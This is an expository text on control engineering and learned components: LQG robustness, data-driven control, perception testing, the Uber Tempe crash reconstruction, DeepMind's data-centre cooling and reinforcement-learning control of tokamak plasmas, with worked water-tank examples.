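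Engineers often avoid dual control by learning about the plant first. They run a test and fit a model, which is how the tank's engineer arrived at b = 1.12, and then control the plant as if the model were correct. This works as long as the plant doesn't change afterwards.

### An optimum without a safety margin

A tank that meets every condition of the separation principle has the lowest possible average cost, provided that the model is exactly right. Engineers measure how much model error the loop can tolerate with the gain margin, the range of factors by which the real actuator's effect can differ from the modelled one before the loop becomes unstable. When the controller can measure every state variable, the best rule for a quadratic cost always has a generous margin. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that no margin is guaranteed when an estimator has to supply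 the missing variables.

Doyle's example is a plant with two state variables and only one sensor, and it is unstable without control. The process control researcher Sigurd Skogestad recalculated it in an open letter to Doyle, *doyle counterexample*. With moderate weights and noise levels, the loop becomes unstable if the actuator is 6% stronger or 8% weaker than the model assumes. No choice of weights raises the upper limit above 6.25%, and penalising deviations more heavily or assuming larger disturbances can make it arbitrarily small. A controller that could measure both state variables would tolerate any actuator strength from about half the modelled value upwards.

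A design can be robust without a guarantee. The tank's controller, including its estimator, stays stable with a heater up to ten times as strong as the model assumes, compared with four times for the raw rule u = −0.5y. Doyle's result means that an engineer has to check each design's margin, because optimality doesn't guarantee one.

One remedy goes against the idea of separate design. Skogestad changed where the estimator assumed disturbances enter the plant, then had it assume they were unrealistically large. The estimator was no longer the best one for the real noise, but the loop could now tolerate an actuator with anything from about half to 167 times its modelled strength. A team responsible only for the estimate's accuracy would have no reason to make this change. Skogestad also tried a standard industrial controller that responds to the deviation, its accumulated sum and its rate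 of change. It had good margins too, even though it contains no model of the plant.

The same fragility makes such plants hard to learn from data. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2026) derives a minimum for the extra LQG cost of a controller learned from recordings. The minimum is high when the cost is sensitive to small errors in parts of the model about which the recordings contain little information. It applies to any method that turns recordings into a stabilising linear controller. Plants inspired by Doyle's example need large amounts of data, even when the learner is given a longer history of readings.

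### From recorded data to action without a model

Every designer so far has started from a model, but direct data-driven control goes from recordings to actions without identifying one. Much of the recent work relies on the fundamental lemma, which Jan Willems and co-authors published in 2005. *Willems' Fundamental Lemma for State-space Systems and its Extension to Multiple Datasets* (2020) states that a single "sufficiently exciting" trajectory of a linear system is enough to describe all the trajectories the system can produce.

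For example, someone records two minutes of a tank without noise. In the first minute, the water starts at +2, the heater goes down by 1 and the water ends at +1. In the second, the water starts at +1, the heater goes up by 1 and the water ends at +2. Written as start, adjustment and end, these minutes are (2, −1, 1) and (1, 1, 2). Because the system is linear, any sum or multiple of recorded minutes is another possible minute. Subtracting the second list from the first gives (1, −2, −1), so water that is 1 degree too warm will end up 1 degree too cold if the heater goes down by 2. This is correct, even though nobody has turned the heater down by 2 and the calculation didn't use the heater's strength.

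It works only if the recording contains enough variety. If the heater had followed the rule u = −0.5x during both minutes, the lists would have been (2, −1, 1) and (1, −0.5, 0.5). The second is half of the first, so no combination of them could show what happens under a different rule. The precise condition, given in *A quantitative and constructive proof of Willems' Fundamental Lemma and its implications* (2022), is that the recorded inputs must be "persistently exciting" of order L + n, where L is the length of the trajectories to be described and n is the number of state variables. This means that no fixed linear equation links the inputs in every stretch of L + n consecutive steps. Even a log covering years of operation may fail this condition if the plant ran smoothly under one controller.

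In *Data-Enabled Predictive Control*, Coulson, Lygeros and Dörfler (2018) turned the lemma into a control method called DeePC. It resembles model predictive control, a widely used method in which the controller uses a model to plan several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. DeePC replaces the model with the recordings and looks for the combination of recorded segments that starts from the present state and minimizes the objective function. Coulson and colleagues showed that the two methods are equivalent for a linear system without noise.

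Noise in the recorded data can lead to false predictions, as the tank shows. Suppose two recorded minutes began identically, with the water at +2 and the heater going down by 1, but ended at 1.5 and 0.5 because of different disturbances. Subtracting the second minute from the first gives (0, 0, 1), which would mean that water on target warms by 1 degree with the heater unchanged. With the water at +4, an optimiser can subtract four times this difference from its plan and predict that the water will return to target with the heater unchanged.

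DeePC therefore needs a penalty on such combinations, and the designer must choose its weight, λ. One version penalises only combinations that change the predicted outcome without changing the starting state or the inputs. As λ grows, this version turns into subspace predictive control, an older method that uses least squares to fit a formula for several future steps to the data, which is effectively a model. *On Direct vs Indirect Data-Driven Predictive Control* (Krishnan and Pasqualetti, 2021) treats direct control as using an implicit estimate of the system's behaviour and indirect control as using an explicit one.

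### Is it better to fit a model first?

According to *Noise Sensitivity of the Semidefinite Programs for Direct Data-Driven LQR* (2024), direct and indirect methods find the same optimal rule if the recordings are noise-free and varied enough. The disagreement over which method to use is about noisy and limited data.

The argument for designing a controller directly from data is that fitting a model first minimises prediction errors, not the criterion by which the controller will be judged. *Robust Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2021) adds that identification methods often report uncertainty in a form that robust control methods cannot use, and that working directly from the data can avoid this mismatch. *Unifying Direct and Indirect Learning for Safe Control of Linear Systems* (2025) says that direct learning sometimes needs less data, but that identification can use prior knowledge,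 such as a known physical law. It proposes a method that combines direct learning with identification.

Bitmead (2025), in *The Milieu, Science & Logic of Feedback Control*, is sceptical of calls to skip modelling, and quotes Karl Åström's warning that the cardinal sin in control is "to believe that the plant is given". Smith (2025), in *Data as models?*, points to two weaknesses of DeePC and its relatives: they need a penalty to balance estimation against control, and they cannot deal effectively with unmeasured disturbances. The tank's cold water and draughts are examples.

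The indirect route works well for the tank. A controller designed as if the engineer's b = 1.12 were correct multiplies its estimate by 0.48 instead of 0.5, which raises the average cost from 3 to about 3.007, still well below the 3.09 of the best direct rule without memory. The comparison somewhat favors the indirect route, because the engineer already knew the form of the equation and both noise variances, and had borrowed an accurate thermometer. But engineers often have this sort of prior knowledge.

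Recent theory suggests that neither route can be best in every case. *Fundamental Limitations of Data-Driven Control* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measures a data-driven controller by how much worse it performs, on average, than one designed with the true model. The paper first illustrates the problem with the task of estimating a number between −1 and 1 from one measurement with a noise variance of 0.5. Reporting the measurement itself gives a total squared error of 1.0 over the interval. Ignoring the measurement and always answering 0 gives 0.67, and no method does better when the number is 0. A Bayesian estimate that treats all values in the interval as equally likely beforehand gives 0.39, and no method can get below 0.37.

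Controllers have the same kind of limit. He and colleagues call it a waterbed effect, because pushing the error below the limit for some plants raises it for others. They also find that plants that are hard to identify are hard to control from data by any method. These are plants whose inputs have little effect and whose deviations die away slowly.

*Fundamental Limits of Data-Driven Predictive Control* (2026), by the same group, compares specific methods on simulated plants with one state variable, using 20 recorded steps for each. Subspace predictive control did worse than the lower limit across the whole range of plants, because it fits the formula for each future step separately and the redundant coefficients add variance. DeePC did best for plants whose deviations die away almost at once. Lowering its penalty λ improved its results for those plants but worsened them for slower ones.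 Averaging over all plausible plants, weighted by how well each fits the data, gave the lowest total error. The simulations covered only simple plants with no limits on their inputs, and the ranking could change for larger ones.

Fitting a model worked better in a different test. In *Direct vs. Indirect Data-Driven Control*, Vuille, Berger and Jungers (2026) compared two ways to guarantee, at a stated level of confidence, that deviations die out in systems that switch between several linear behaviours, such as a tank whose lid is repeatedly removed and replaced. The direct method uses the data to find a measure of distance that shrinks at every step. The indirect method fits a model of each behaviour, bounds the model's error and accounts for that bound in the guarantee. On their benchmark with little noise, both methods produced a guarantee, but the indirect one needed less data. With more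 noise, only the indirect method produced a useful guarantee, and it also took less computation.

Part of the dispute comes from too narrow an idea of what identification should deliver. In *The Bayesian Separation Principle for Data-driven Control*, Grimaldi, Baggio and colleagues (2024) ask when a designer can identify the plant first and then design the controller without losing anything. This is possible with any amount of data if identification delivers a probability for every possible model. A single best-fitting model is enough only in the limit of unlimited data, and only in comparison with other unbiased methods. The solution is to pass on the uncertainty along with the estimate, as with the pipe that cracks at 6 degrees. However, someone has to decide beforehand how likely each model is, and the averages over all possible models are often too hard to calculate exactly, so the software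 has to approximate them by sampling.

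## Learned components that turn data into information

DeePC and similar methods start from readings that a controller can use directly, such as a temperature or a heater setting. A camera instead delivers millions of brightness values many times a second. Before a driving program can choose an action, another component has to turn these values into a short list of objects, and engineers now mostly train that component on examples.

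### What makes a component learned

A designed part does what somebody wrote down. A learned component gets its behaviour from data or from trial and error. More exactly, it computes

output = f(input; θ)

where θ stands for all its parameters. The designer chooses the form of f, the training examples and the measure of error, and a training procedure then picks θ. Engineers normally freeze θ before the component goes into service. From then on it is a fixed formula, however long, and the same input gives the same output.

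By this definition, even the tank's model became slightly learned when the engineer fitted b = 1.12, although that one number is far easier to check than the weights of a neural network. Agaev and colleagues define machine learning as methods that train a model by generalising from the solutions of many similar tasks, instead of solving a task directly. Such methods therefore need many solved cases, and the next case has to resemble them.

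An adaptive controller also adjusts parameters, but it does so while running and by a rule the designer wrote. The Moscow glossary includes a version that identifies the unknown parameters of the plant's model in real time and bases the feedback on them. For the tank, this could be a program that re-estimates the thermometer's noise every hour and changes the weight it gives to each reading. A component that keeps learning in use goes further and continues to train on new data, as when a company retrains its network every night on the day's images.

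These components differ in what a test covers. Test results for a frozen network still apply to that network a year later, though its inputs may have changed. For an adaptive controller, the engineer has to examine the rule and every parameter value it can reach, which is manageable if the designer limits the weight to a range of, say, 0.1 to 0.6. If a network is retrained every night, Monday's test results apply only to Monday's version. None of this applies to the tank's temperature estimate, which changes every minute while its formula stays the same.

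### Tasks without an algorithm

The glossary calls a task "intellectual" if people have no algorithm for solving it. Automated control leaves some functions to people because nobody could automate them. Many of these are intellectual tasks, and they are the ones machine learning can take over. An inspector who can tell a bad weld from a good one usually cannot state the rule, so a programmer cannot code it. But the inspector can label ten thousand photographs, and engineers can use them to train a model without stating the rule.

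People still set the goals. Someone has to decide how many sound welds the factory will scrap to catch one bad one, and whoever told the inspector what to label as bad already made part of that decision.

In *Semi-Structured Decision Processes*, Kaliardos (1999) distinguishes between "structured" and "unstructured" parts of a decision system. Structured parts, such as procedures and conventional algorithms, fully prescribe how the system will make a future decision. Unstructured parts include intuition, judgement and neural networks. A designer uses an unstructured part after recognising that nobody understands that part of the task well enough to prescribe it. This defers decisions from design to operation, and in return the system tends to become more flexible and robust. The tank's designer settled the response to a reading of +4 before the program ran, whereas the designer of a weld inspector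 leaves the decision about each weld until the inspector is operating.

Neural networks resemble intuition in that their designers don't work out every response in advance. But once a network is frozen, its response to any given image is fixed, and anyone with the network and the image can compute it. Unlike a foreman's judgement, the network can be run on a million images before it goes into service, and the run can be repeated with identical results, so engineers can learn much of its behaviour early.

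### Four jobs before the decision

Learned components do four main jobs between the sensors and the decision.

| Job | What goes in | What comes out | How engineers measure error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects | Camera images, laser or radar scans | A label, a position and usually a confidence for each object | Objects missed, false detections, overlap with the true outline |
| Estimating what no sensor measures | Readings of other quantities | A number, ideally with its variance | Average squared difference from a reference measurement |
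| Predicting | Recent positions and speeds, the surroundings | One or more future paths, perhaps with probabilities | Average distance between the predicted and actual paths |
| Detecting faults | Readings and the values expected | An alarm, perhaps with a cause | False alarms, missed faults, delay |

Object recognition makes two kinds of error, false alarms and misses, and adjusting the confidence threshold to reduce one increases the other. If the program reports only objects with a confidence above 90%, it will raise few false alarms but miss more people. Lowering the threshold to 30% does the opposite. A single accuracy figure doesn't show this tradeoff, and the choice of threshold depends on how serious a miss would be in the plant.

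Estimation includes inferring quantities that no sensor measures, such as product quality. In a chemical plant, temperature and pressure readings may arrive every second, but the laboratory may analyse the product only twice a day. A network can learn to estimate the quality between analyses, but it has only about 700 laboratory results a year to learn from, even though the plant records tens of millions of sensor readings.

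Correct answers for training a predictor are plentiful, because engineers can record what happens next. But people react to the machine. A pedestrian may stop for a fast car and keep walking in front of a slow one, so a predictor trained on recorded traffic learns how pedestrians behave around the drivers in the recordings, which may differ from how they behave around the automated car.

Most plants have years of data from normal running but only a handful of breakdowns, so engineers often detect faults by modelling normal behaviour and raising an alarm when the readings depart from it. The tank's estimator already provides such a model. The difference between each reading and the estimator's prediction, which I will call the surprise, should have a variance of 4, with 2 from the prediction and 2 from the thermometer. Suppose an alarm goes off whenever the average squared surprise over 20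 minutes exceeds 8. With a healthy thermometer, this happens by chance in one 20-minute window out of 200, or about once every three days. If the thermometer wears out and its noise variance rises to 8, the surprises have a variance of 12, and the alarm goes off in about 86% of windows. A higher threshold would cause fewer false alarms but take longer to detect the fault.

All these error figures depend on keeping the test data separate from the training data. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on others. A data leak, in which the same items appear in both training and testing, hides the overfitting. Leaks happen easily with video, because two frames a thirtieth of a second apart are nearly identical. Shuffling the frames before dividing them puts near-copies in both sets, so a careful engineer divides the data by journey.

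### Putting the component in a loop

A detector's score on still images is a poor guide to how the car that uses it will brake. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) tests detection in a simulated loop instead. It compares ways of choosing where an object detector should run, including a new method that shows the planner hypothetical objects and uses its response to guide the detector. The simulated car drives 155 routes, each with three traffic patterns. A route follower steers and sets the target speed without information about other road users, while a separate controller brakes based on the scene the detection software reports. Because everything else stays the same, differences in braking come from perception.

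The study counts a mistake only when it affects the decision, so that the car fails to brake when the simulator's true state requires it or brakes hard unnecessarily. If the detector misses a pedestrian on a distant pavement, that does not count. The planner-guided method had significantly fewer unnecessary hard-braking events than every other detection pipeline. It also had the fewest missed braking episodes, but the difference was significant for only two of the other pipelines.

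Braking could not have prevented most of the collisions on these routes, so the study does not judge the detector by the collision count. It excludes side and rear impacts, and cases where the need to brake arose too late. The time allowed is the speed divided by 6 m/s², plus 0.4 seconds, or 2.4 seconds at 12 metres per second. The study presents its results as a measure of braking behaviour, not of driving safety, which is sensible because the test car could not swerve.

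Learned motion predictors give less consistent results. *Closing the Loop* (2025) pairs learned and kinematic predictors with two planners in a simulation of busy, interactive traffic. A kinematic predictor extends the present motion, for instance by assuming that every car keeps its speed. Prediction accuracy affected the two planners differently, and in one setting the kinematic predictor gave the best results, with lower collision rates and more time before a potential collision. This may be because planners leave larger gaps when forecasts are crude, but the simulation does not establish that.

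*Measuring What Matters* (2025) therefore defines a predictor's quality as the expected quality of the driving when a planner uses its predictions. This is the right quantity, but it depends on the planner as well as the predictor. That is awkward for anyone who sells predictors, because a customer with a different planner would have to measure it again.

A score on still images also doesn't measure timing. Gammelli and colleagues report that a typical drone performs about 30 object detections, 10 motion plans, 200 flight-control commands and 2 updates of its three-dimensional map each second. The planner may therefore be using a map that is half a second old. At 10 metres a second, the drone moves 5 metres in that time, however accurate the map was when it was made.

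### Same accuracy, different danger

The tank gives average accuracy its best case. Its control rule turns the heater by half the estimated deviation. If the estimate is wrong by e, the heater setting is wrong by e/2. Counting this minute's heater effort and all later consequences, a setting that is wrong by d adds 4d² to the cost, which here is e². The cost with perfect measurement was 2 per minute, so

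average cost = 2 + average squared error of the estimate

This holds whether the estimator is designed or learned, and no matter how its errors are spread over time. An engineer can calculate the average cost from the average squared error alone, provided it is measured while the loop is running.

Estimators with the same accuracy and average cost can differ in safety, depending on whether their errors come singly or in runs. Suppose an estimator is exact in 99% of minutes and reads 6 degrees too cold in the other 1%. Its average squared error is 0.36, so the average cost is 2.36. If the errors come one at a time, each pushes the water to about 3 degrees above target, and the next correct estimate starts to bring it back. The water passes 6 degrees above target, where the pipe cracks, about once every two weeks. If the same errors come in runs of ten minutes, the accuracy and average cost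 stay the same, but the controller keeps heating water that it should be cooling. The temperature climbs to 3 degrees above target, then 4.5, then 5.25, and on towards 6. With the usual disturbances added, it passes the limit more than once a day.

Real errors tend to come in runs. A camera that misses a cyclist against a low sun will probably miss the same cyclist in the next frame, because the picture has hardly changed.

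Researchers on automated driving have more evidence on this than most, because they routinely use two kinds of test. An open-loop test feeds recorded data to the software and compares its output with what happened. In a closed-loop test, usually a simulation, the software's output affects the next image it receives. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives four reasons why the results disagree. Open-loop tests use situations that an expert driver got into, while closed-loop tests make the software deal with situations that its own earlier output led to. Open-loop tests often penalise reasonable alternatives to what the expert did. They also usually leave out other road users' reactions and any rule violations. Finally, closed-loop results depend on the controller, the simulator and chance.

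Most of the numbers come from software that also plans the car's path. In one set of simulated drives, *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) found that plans from drives ending in a collision were a median of 1.2 metres from the human driver's path, compared with 2.0 metres for plans from completed drives. Adjusting the plans by a few centimetres raised the closed-loop scores of two systems by 16.5 and 9.5 points. An average distance gives a centimetre the same weight beside a parked truck as on an empty road.

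Recorded data still have some use in testing. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares results for eight methods and finds a correlation of 0.90 between closed-loop driving and an open-loop score that takes safety into account. For average distance from the recorded path, the correlation is −0.36. The study calls that uncorrelated, but with so few methods the figure is also compatible with a moderate link between smaller distances and better driving. *DriveHierarchy* (2026) tested vision-language models, which process images and text together. Rankings on recorded tasks correlated with closed-loop rankings at 0.66 for grounding the model in what is visible, 0.60 for putting the scene together and 0.42 for higher-level reasoning. Open-loop scores are good enough to discard weak candidates with little effort, but not to certify the one that remains.

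### When the thermometer wears out

Distribution shift can affect the tank's designed controllers as well as learned components. An unnoticed rise in the thermometer's noise variance from 2 to 8 would be one example.

The direct rule u = −0.29y has no estimator. Under the new noise, the variance of the temperature settles at 3.37 and that of the heater adjustment at 0.96, so the cost is 3.37 + 2 × 0.96 = 5.29. The estimator still gives each reading a weight of one half. If E is the variance of its error, then

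E = ¼(E + 1) + ¼ × 8

which gives E = 3 and a cost of 5.00. Meanwhile, the program goes on reporting a variance of 1. An engineer who knew about the wear would reduce the weight to 0.30. That brings E down to 2.37 and the cost to 4.37, with the heater rule unchanged.

| Controller | Cost with noise variance 2 | Cost with noise variance 8 |
|---|---|---|
| u = −0.29y | 3.09 | 5.29 |
| Estimator designed for a noise variance of 2 | 3.00 | 5.00 |
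| Estimator redesigned for a noise variance of 8 | 3.33 | 4.37 |

The wear raises the estimator's cost by 2.00, and redesign can recover only 0.63 of that. The other 1.37 is due to the worse thermometer, and only a better thermometer can remove it.

A learned estimator would do no better. A network trained on a long record from the healthy thermometer, with an accurate instrument supplying the true temperatures, would learn nearly the same formula, because the weight of one half minimises the squared error under those conditions. When the noise rises, the network's cost would also rise to about 5.00.

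The designed estimator is easier to repair when the thermometer's noise changes. One line sets the noise variance to 2, so a technician can measure the thermometer, change the number to 8 and recalculate the weight in a minute. The network has no single number to change, because the old noise level influenced all its weights. The engineer has to borrow the accurate instrument again and collect new examples.

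An adaptive controller could make the designed repair by itself, within limits. For the estimator with a weight of one half, the variances of the thermometer noise and the disturbance add up to 0.75 times the variance of the surprises. If the surprises have a variance of 12 and the controller assumes that the disturbance variance is still 1, it calculates a noise variance of 9 − 1 = 8. But a lid left off might have raised the disturbance variance to 7 while the thermometer was fine, and the surprises would have the same variance. The controller would then reduce the weight to 0.30 when it should be 0.81. The two cases differ in the order of the surprises. A positive surprise tends to be followed by a negative one if the thermometer is worn, and by another positive one if the water is disturbed. A designer has to think of this check in advance, but the assumptions are few enough to go through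 one by one.

There is no comparable list for a camera network. Its main assumption is that new images resemble the training images in the ways that affect its output, and nobody knows exactly what those ways are. A new kind of streetlamp might make a difference even if snow does not. Some networks also output a confidence estimate, but they learned to do so from the same old data, so the estimate can be as out of date as the worn thermometer's variance of 1.

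### Tempe, 18 March 2018

An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across four lanes of road at night, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo running Uber's developmental driving system, with an operator behind the wheel to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructs what the software did in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

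| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle, by radar | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, by laser scanner | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
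| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane. The car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path. The system suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | An alarm sounds, and the system plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | The operator takes the wheel |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough for the car to stop. It was about 50 metres away 2.6 seconds before impact, and braking within the system's own limits, including the gradual build-up its designers required, would have stopped it in about 42 metres. But the system didn't correctly predict where she was going, in large part because the predictor was designed to stop using an object's earlier positions whenever its classification changed. Speed can't be calculated from a single position, so the predictor treated her as stationary or assumed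 she would travel along the lane, the typical goal of a vehicle or bicycle. Her earlier positions were still valid after the classification changed, but once the predictor had stopped using them, no later step could make up for the loss.

"Bicycle" is a forgivable label for a single image of a person pushing a bicycle. The harm came from changes in the label over time, which a test on single images would not detect. The design also did not account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. Uber's test cars had travelled the route about 50,000 times before the crash, which shows that mileage is a poor measure of whether a design covers the cases that matter.

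Uber's engineers deliberately suppressed the braking because they worried that false detections would make the car brake violently for nothing. They defined an emergency as a need to brake harder than 7 m/s² or to apply the brakes too abruptly, and in an emergency the system waited one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. No alarm sounded at the start of that second, in which the car covered almost 19 metres. Afterwards, the system would brake at its limit only if that could prevent the collision altogether, not just make it less severe. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

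Volvo's emergency braking was off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so these results probably overstate the system's performance somewhat, but they are still far better than what happened in the actual crash.

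This left the operator as the main protection. Phone records show that she was streaming a television programme. She looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash, and for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture, including poor risk assessment and poor supervision of operators. Uber had earlier removed the second operator from its cars, and it seldom checked the recordings of the remaining one.

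Object classification is a typical job for a learned component, but the rules that discarded the track and delayed the brakes were design decisions, so Uber could change them directly. Its revised software kept an object's history when the label changed and braked at its limit even when braking could only soften an impact. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that the new version would have recognised Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact, though the engineers already knew which crash the software had to avoid.

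## Learned components that choose the action

Uber could change its car's one-second braking delay because an engineer had written it into the code. When a learned component chooses the action, there may be no such line to change. How much that matters depends on where the component sits in the chain from data to decision and on what surrounds it.

### Four designs

| Design | Path through the chain | The tank |
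|---|---|---|
| Learned model in an optimiser | Readings, estimate, learned prediction for each option, choice by a written criterion, command | The program predicts the result of several heater settings with b = 1.12 and picks the cheapest |
| Learned policy acting on an estimate | Readings, estimate, learned choice, command | A Kalman filter supplies +2 and a network answers −1 |
| End-to-end system | Readings, one network, command | A network receives +4 and sets the heater |
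| Language-model agent | Request in words, plan, calls to conventional controllers, results back to the agent | Someone asks for water 2 degrees warmer until noon. The agent changes the target and the ordinary controller works the heater |

An optimiser with a learned model still compares options by a criterion that somebody wrote, so the designer can change the criterion without changing the network. Suppose the tank's owner wants to use the heater less and raises the weight on its effort from 2 to 20. The equation for the best rule now gives p = 5, the controller multiplies its estimate by 0.2 instead of 0.5, and the average cost is 6 per minute. A policy trained under the old weight keeps multiplying by 0.5 until someone retrains it, and its average cost under the new criterion is 9 per minute. Engineers can reduce the need for retraining by giving the network its target as an extra input,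 but the network then works only within the range of targets used in training.

The optimiser tends to choose settings for which the learned model's prediction is too favourable. Suppose 100 combinations of settings would all use the same energy, and the model's prediction for each is off by a random amount, typically 5%. The combination with the lowest prediction will look about 12.5% better than it is. With only 10 combinations, the difference is about 7.7%. A larger search therefore needs a more accurate model, or some way to discard predictions that the model has little basis for.

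An end-to-end network may still estimate the state somewhere inside its weights, but it gives the engineer no explicit estimate to check. Discussing robots that go straight from camera images to movements, Gammelli and colleagues argue that merging the steps reorganises their functions but does not remove them.

The language-model agent works above the control loop. The Texaco computer of 1959 did something similar when it adjusted the set points of other controllers, but its programmers chose in advance which set points it would adjust and how. The language model works out its procedure when it receives the request.

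### From advice to command in Google's data centres

Google's data centres use pumps, fans and chillers to cool thousands of servers. In 2016 Google and DeepMind, its AI laboratory, built a system that recommended better settings for this equipment. Data-centre managers decided whether to follow each recommendation, and the system cut cooling energy by about 40%, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). DeepMind announced a 40% cut in the cooling bill.

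The operators learned some new practices from the recommendations, such as spreading the load over more machines. But carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and the operators asked whether the savings were possible without the manual work. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the version that followed. Every five minutes, the software reads thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect future energy use and temperature, and the software picks the combination with the lowest predicted energy use that satisfies the safety constraints. The data centre's local control system checks the chosen actions and carries them out.

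This system uses a learned model inside an optimiser. In 2016 the computer already made the predictions and chose the actions, and two years later it also took over approving and executing them. Operators had five minutes between actions, which was enough time to do both, but they gave up the work because it was tedious, whereas the operators of Spain's shunt reactors had too little time to do theirs.

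Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards. The software estimates its confidence in each of billions of possible actions and drops those with low confidence. This is a sensible defence, because an optimiser tends to pick actions whose benefits have been overestimated. The software checks the chosen actions against limits set by the operators, and the local system checks them again against its own limits. Other software monitors the plant for violations and, if it finds one, moves the plant smoothly to a neutral state. The cloud software and the plant stay in constant communication. The old rules remain available as a backup, and an operator can take over at any time.

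Within its limits, the cooling loop runs without a person and can get out of a bad state on its own. It is automatic by Electropedia's definition and automated by the Moscow glossary's, like the tank with a supervisor who never intervenes.

At launch, the direct version used 12% less energy per unit of cooling than the sites had used before, and nine months later it used about 30% less. Because the comparison is with past use, other changes at the sites may account for part of the savings. Gamble and Gao credit the improvement to data, since the number of training examples rose from roughly 12 million to more than 80 million over the same months. That is plausible, but the engineers' growing experience with the system may also have contributed.

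The two announcements use different measures, so their figures of 40% and 30% do not show that direct control reduced savings by a quarter. Gamble and Gao do write that they deliberately gave up some savings for safety by confining the system to a narrower operating range than it could have used. A system that only recommends actions can make bolder suggestions if a person reviews them first.

Later results from other buildings are smaller. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) describes a much simpler version of the same design, in which the controller learns a linear model of a server hall through random but safe exploration and uses it to plan fan speeds and water flow. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports live experiments that DeepMind and Google ran at two sites with the building-systems company Trane. The savings were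 about 9% at one and 13% at the other, and the team had trouble with evaluation, learning from old records and keeping to constraints.

A review of the whole field, *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), finds that evidence from deployed systems lags behind the development of algorithms. It also notes that researchers who build an accurate forecaster usually report its accuracy but not how much energy a controller would save by using it. The savings can't be inferred from the accuracy, partly because an optimiser tends to choose actions that forecasting errors make look better than they are.

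### Plasma that no person could hold

A tokamak is a ring-shaped vessel used in nuclear fusion research. Magnetic fields inside it hold a plasma, a gas so hot that its electrons have separated from its atoms. The coils that shape the plasma need new voltages thousands of times a second. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) used a neural network to set these voltages at TCV, a research tokamak in Switzerland.

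The conventional controller at such a machine combines a schedule of coil currents, which engineers calculate beforehand, with separate feedback loops for the plasma's position, current and shape. The shape loop uses a program that reconstructs the plasma's shape from magnetic measurements in real time. All these parts already run without a person, but engineers have to redo much of the design whenever physicists want a new shape.

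Degrave and colleagues replaced all of this with one end-to-end network. It sets the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times a second, using measurements from 34 wire loops, 38 magnetic probes and the coils themselves, along with the target shape and current. The control computer has 50 microseconds per cycle for the calculation, which limited the network to about 266,000 parameters.

The network was trained entirely in a simulator. Up to 5,000 copies of the simulation ran at once, and training usually took one to three days. A second, larger network, called the critic, learned to predict how much reward each action would lead to, and the training procedure used those predictions to improve the policy. The critic could have a memory and run slowly because the engineers moved only the policy to the tokamak.

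Because the real machine would differ from the simulator, the team varied the plasma's resistance and pressure between simulated runs and added the delays and noise they had measured on the real sensors and power supplies. They also ended a simulated run, with a large penalty, whenever it crossed an operating limit or entered conditions that the simulator was known to represent badly. Such penalties teach a network to stay away from a limit but, unlike the second check in Google's local control system, can't stop it from crossing one.

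In each experiment, a conventional controller formed the plasma and handed over to the network at a set time. The team aimed to hold the current within 5 kiloamperes and the shape within 2 centimetres. In the basic test, the typical errors were 0.62 kiloamperes and 0.75 centimetres, though the last decimals of the shape error mean little because the program that reconstructs the shape afterwards is accurate only to about a centimetre. One elongated plasma was so unstable that, without control, a vertical displacement would have nearly tripled every 0.7 milliseconds, or every seven control cycles. The network also held two separate plasmas in the vessel for 200 milliseconds.

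These errors measure distance from a target, so they don't show how a conventional controller would have done with the same shapes. Degrave and colleagues think existing methods could probably have held the double plasma too, after a lot more design work. The main gain was avoiding that work. Physicists still chose the shapes, and someone still had to turn each choice into a reward function.

For some quantities the network settled slightly off target. The tank has the same problem if cold water trickles in and cools it by half a degree every minute. Under the rule u = −0.29y, the water settles at 0.5/0.29, or about 1.7, degrees too cold, where the heater balances the trickle. A controller with a memory of how long the water has been too cold can keep turning the heater up. The plasma policy has no such memory. Degrave and colleagues suggest adding one, but warn that a network with memory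 might learn the simulator's quirks too well to work on the tokamak.

A second research group has since applied the approach to DIII-D, a larger tokamak in San Diego. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that replaces both the shape reconstruction and the shape controller, and drives 18 coils every 250 microseconds. Training took less than a day on a cluster of 512 processor threads. The team tested the network at the end of other experiments, so that a failure would do little harm.

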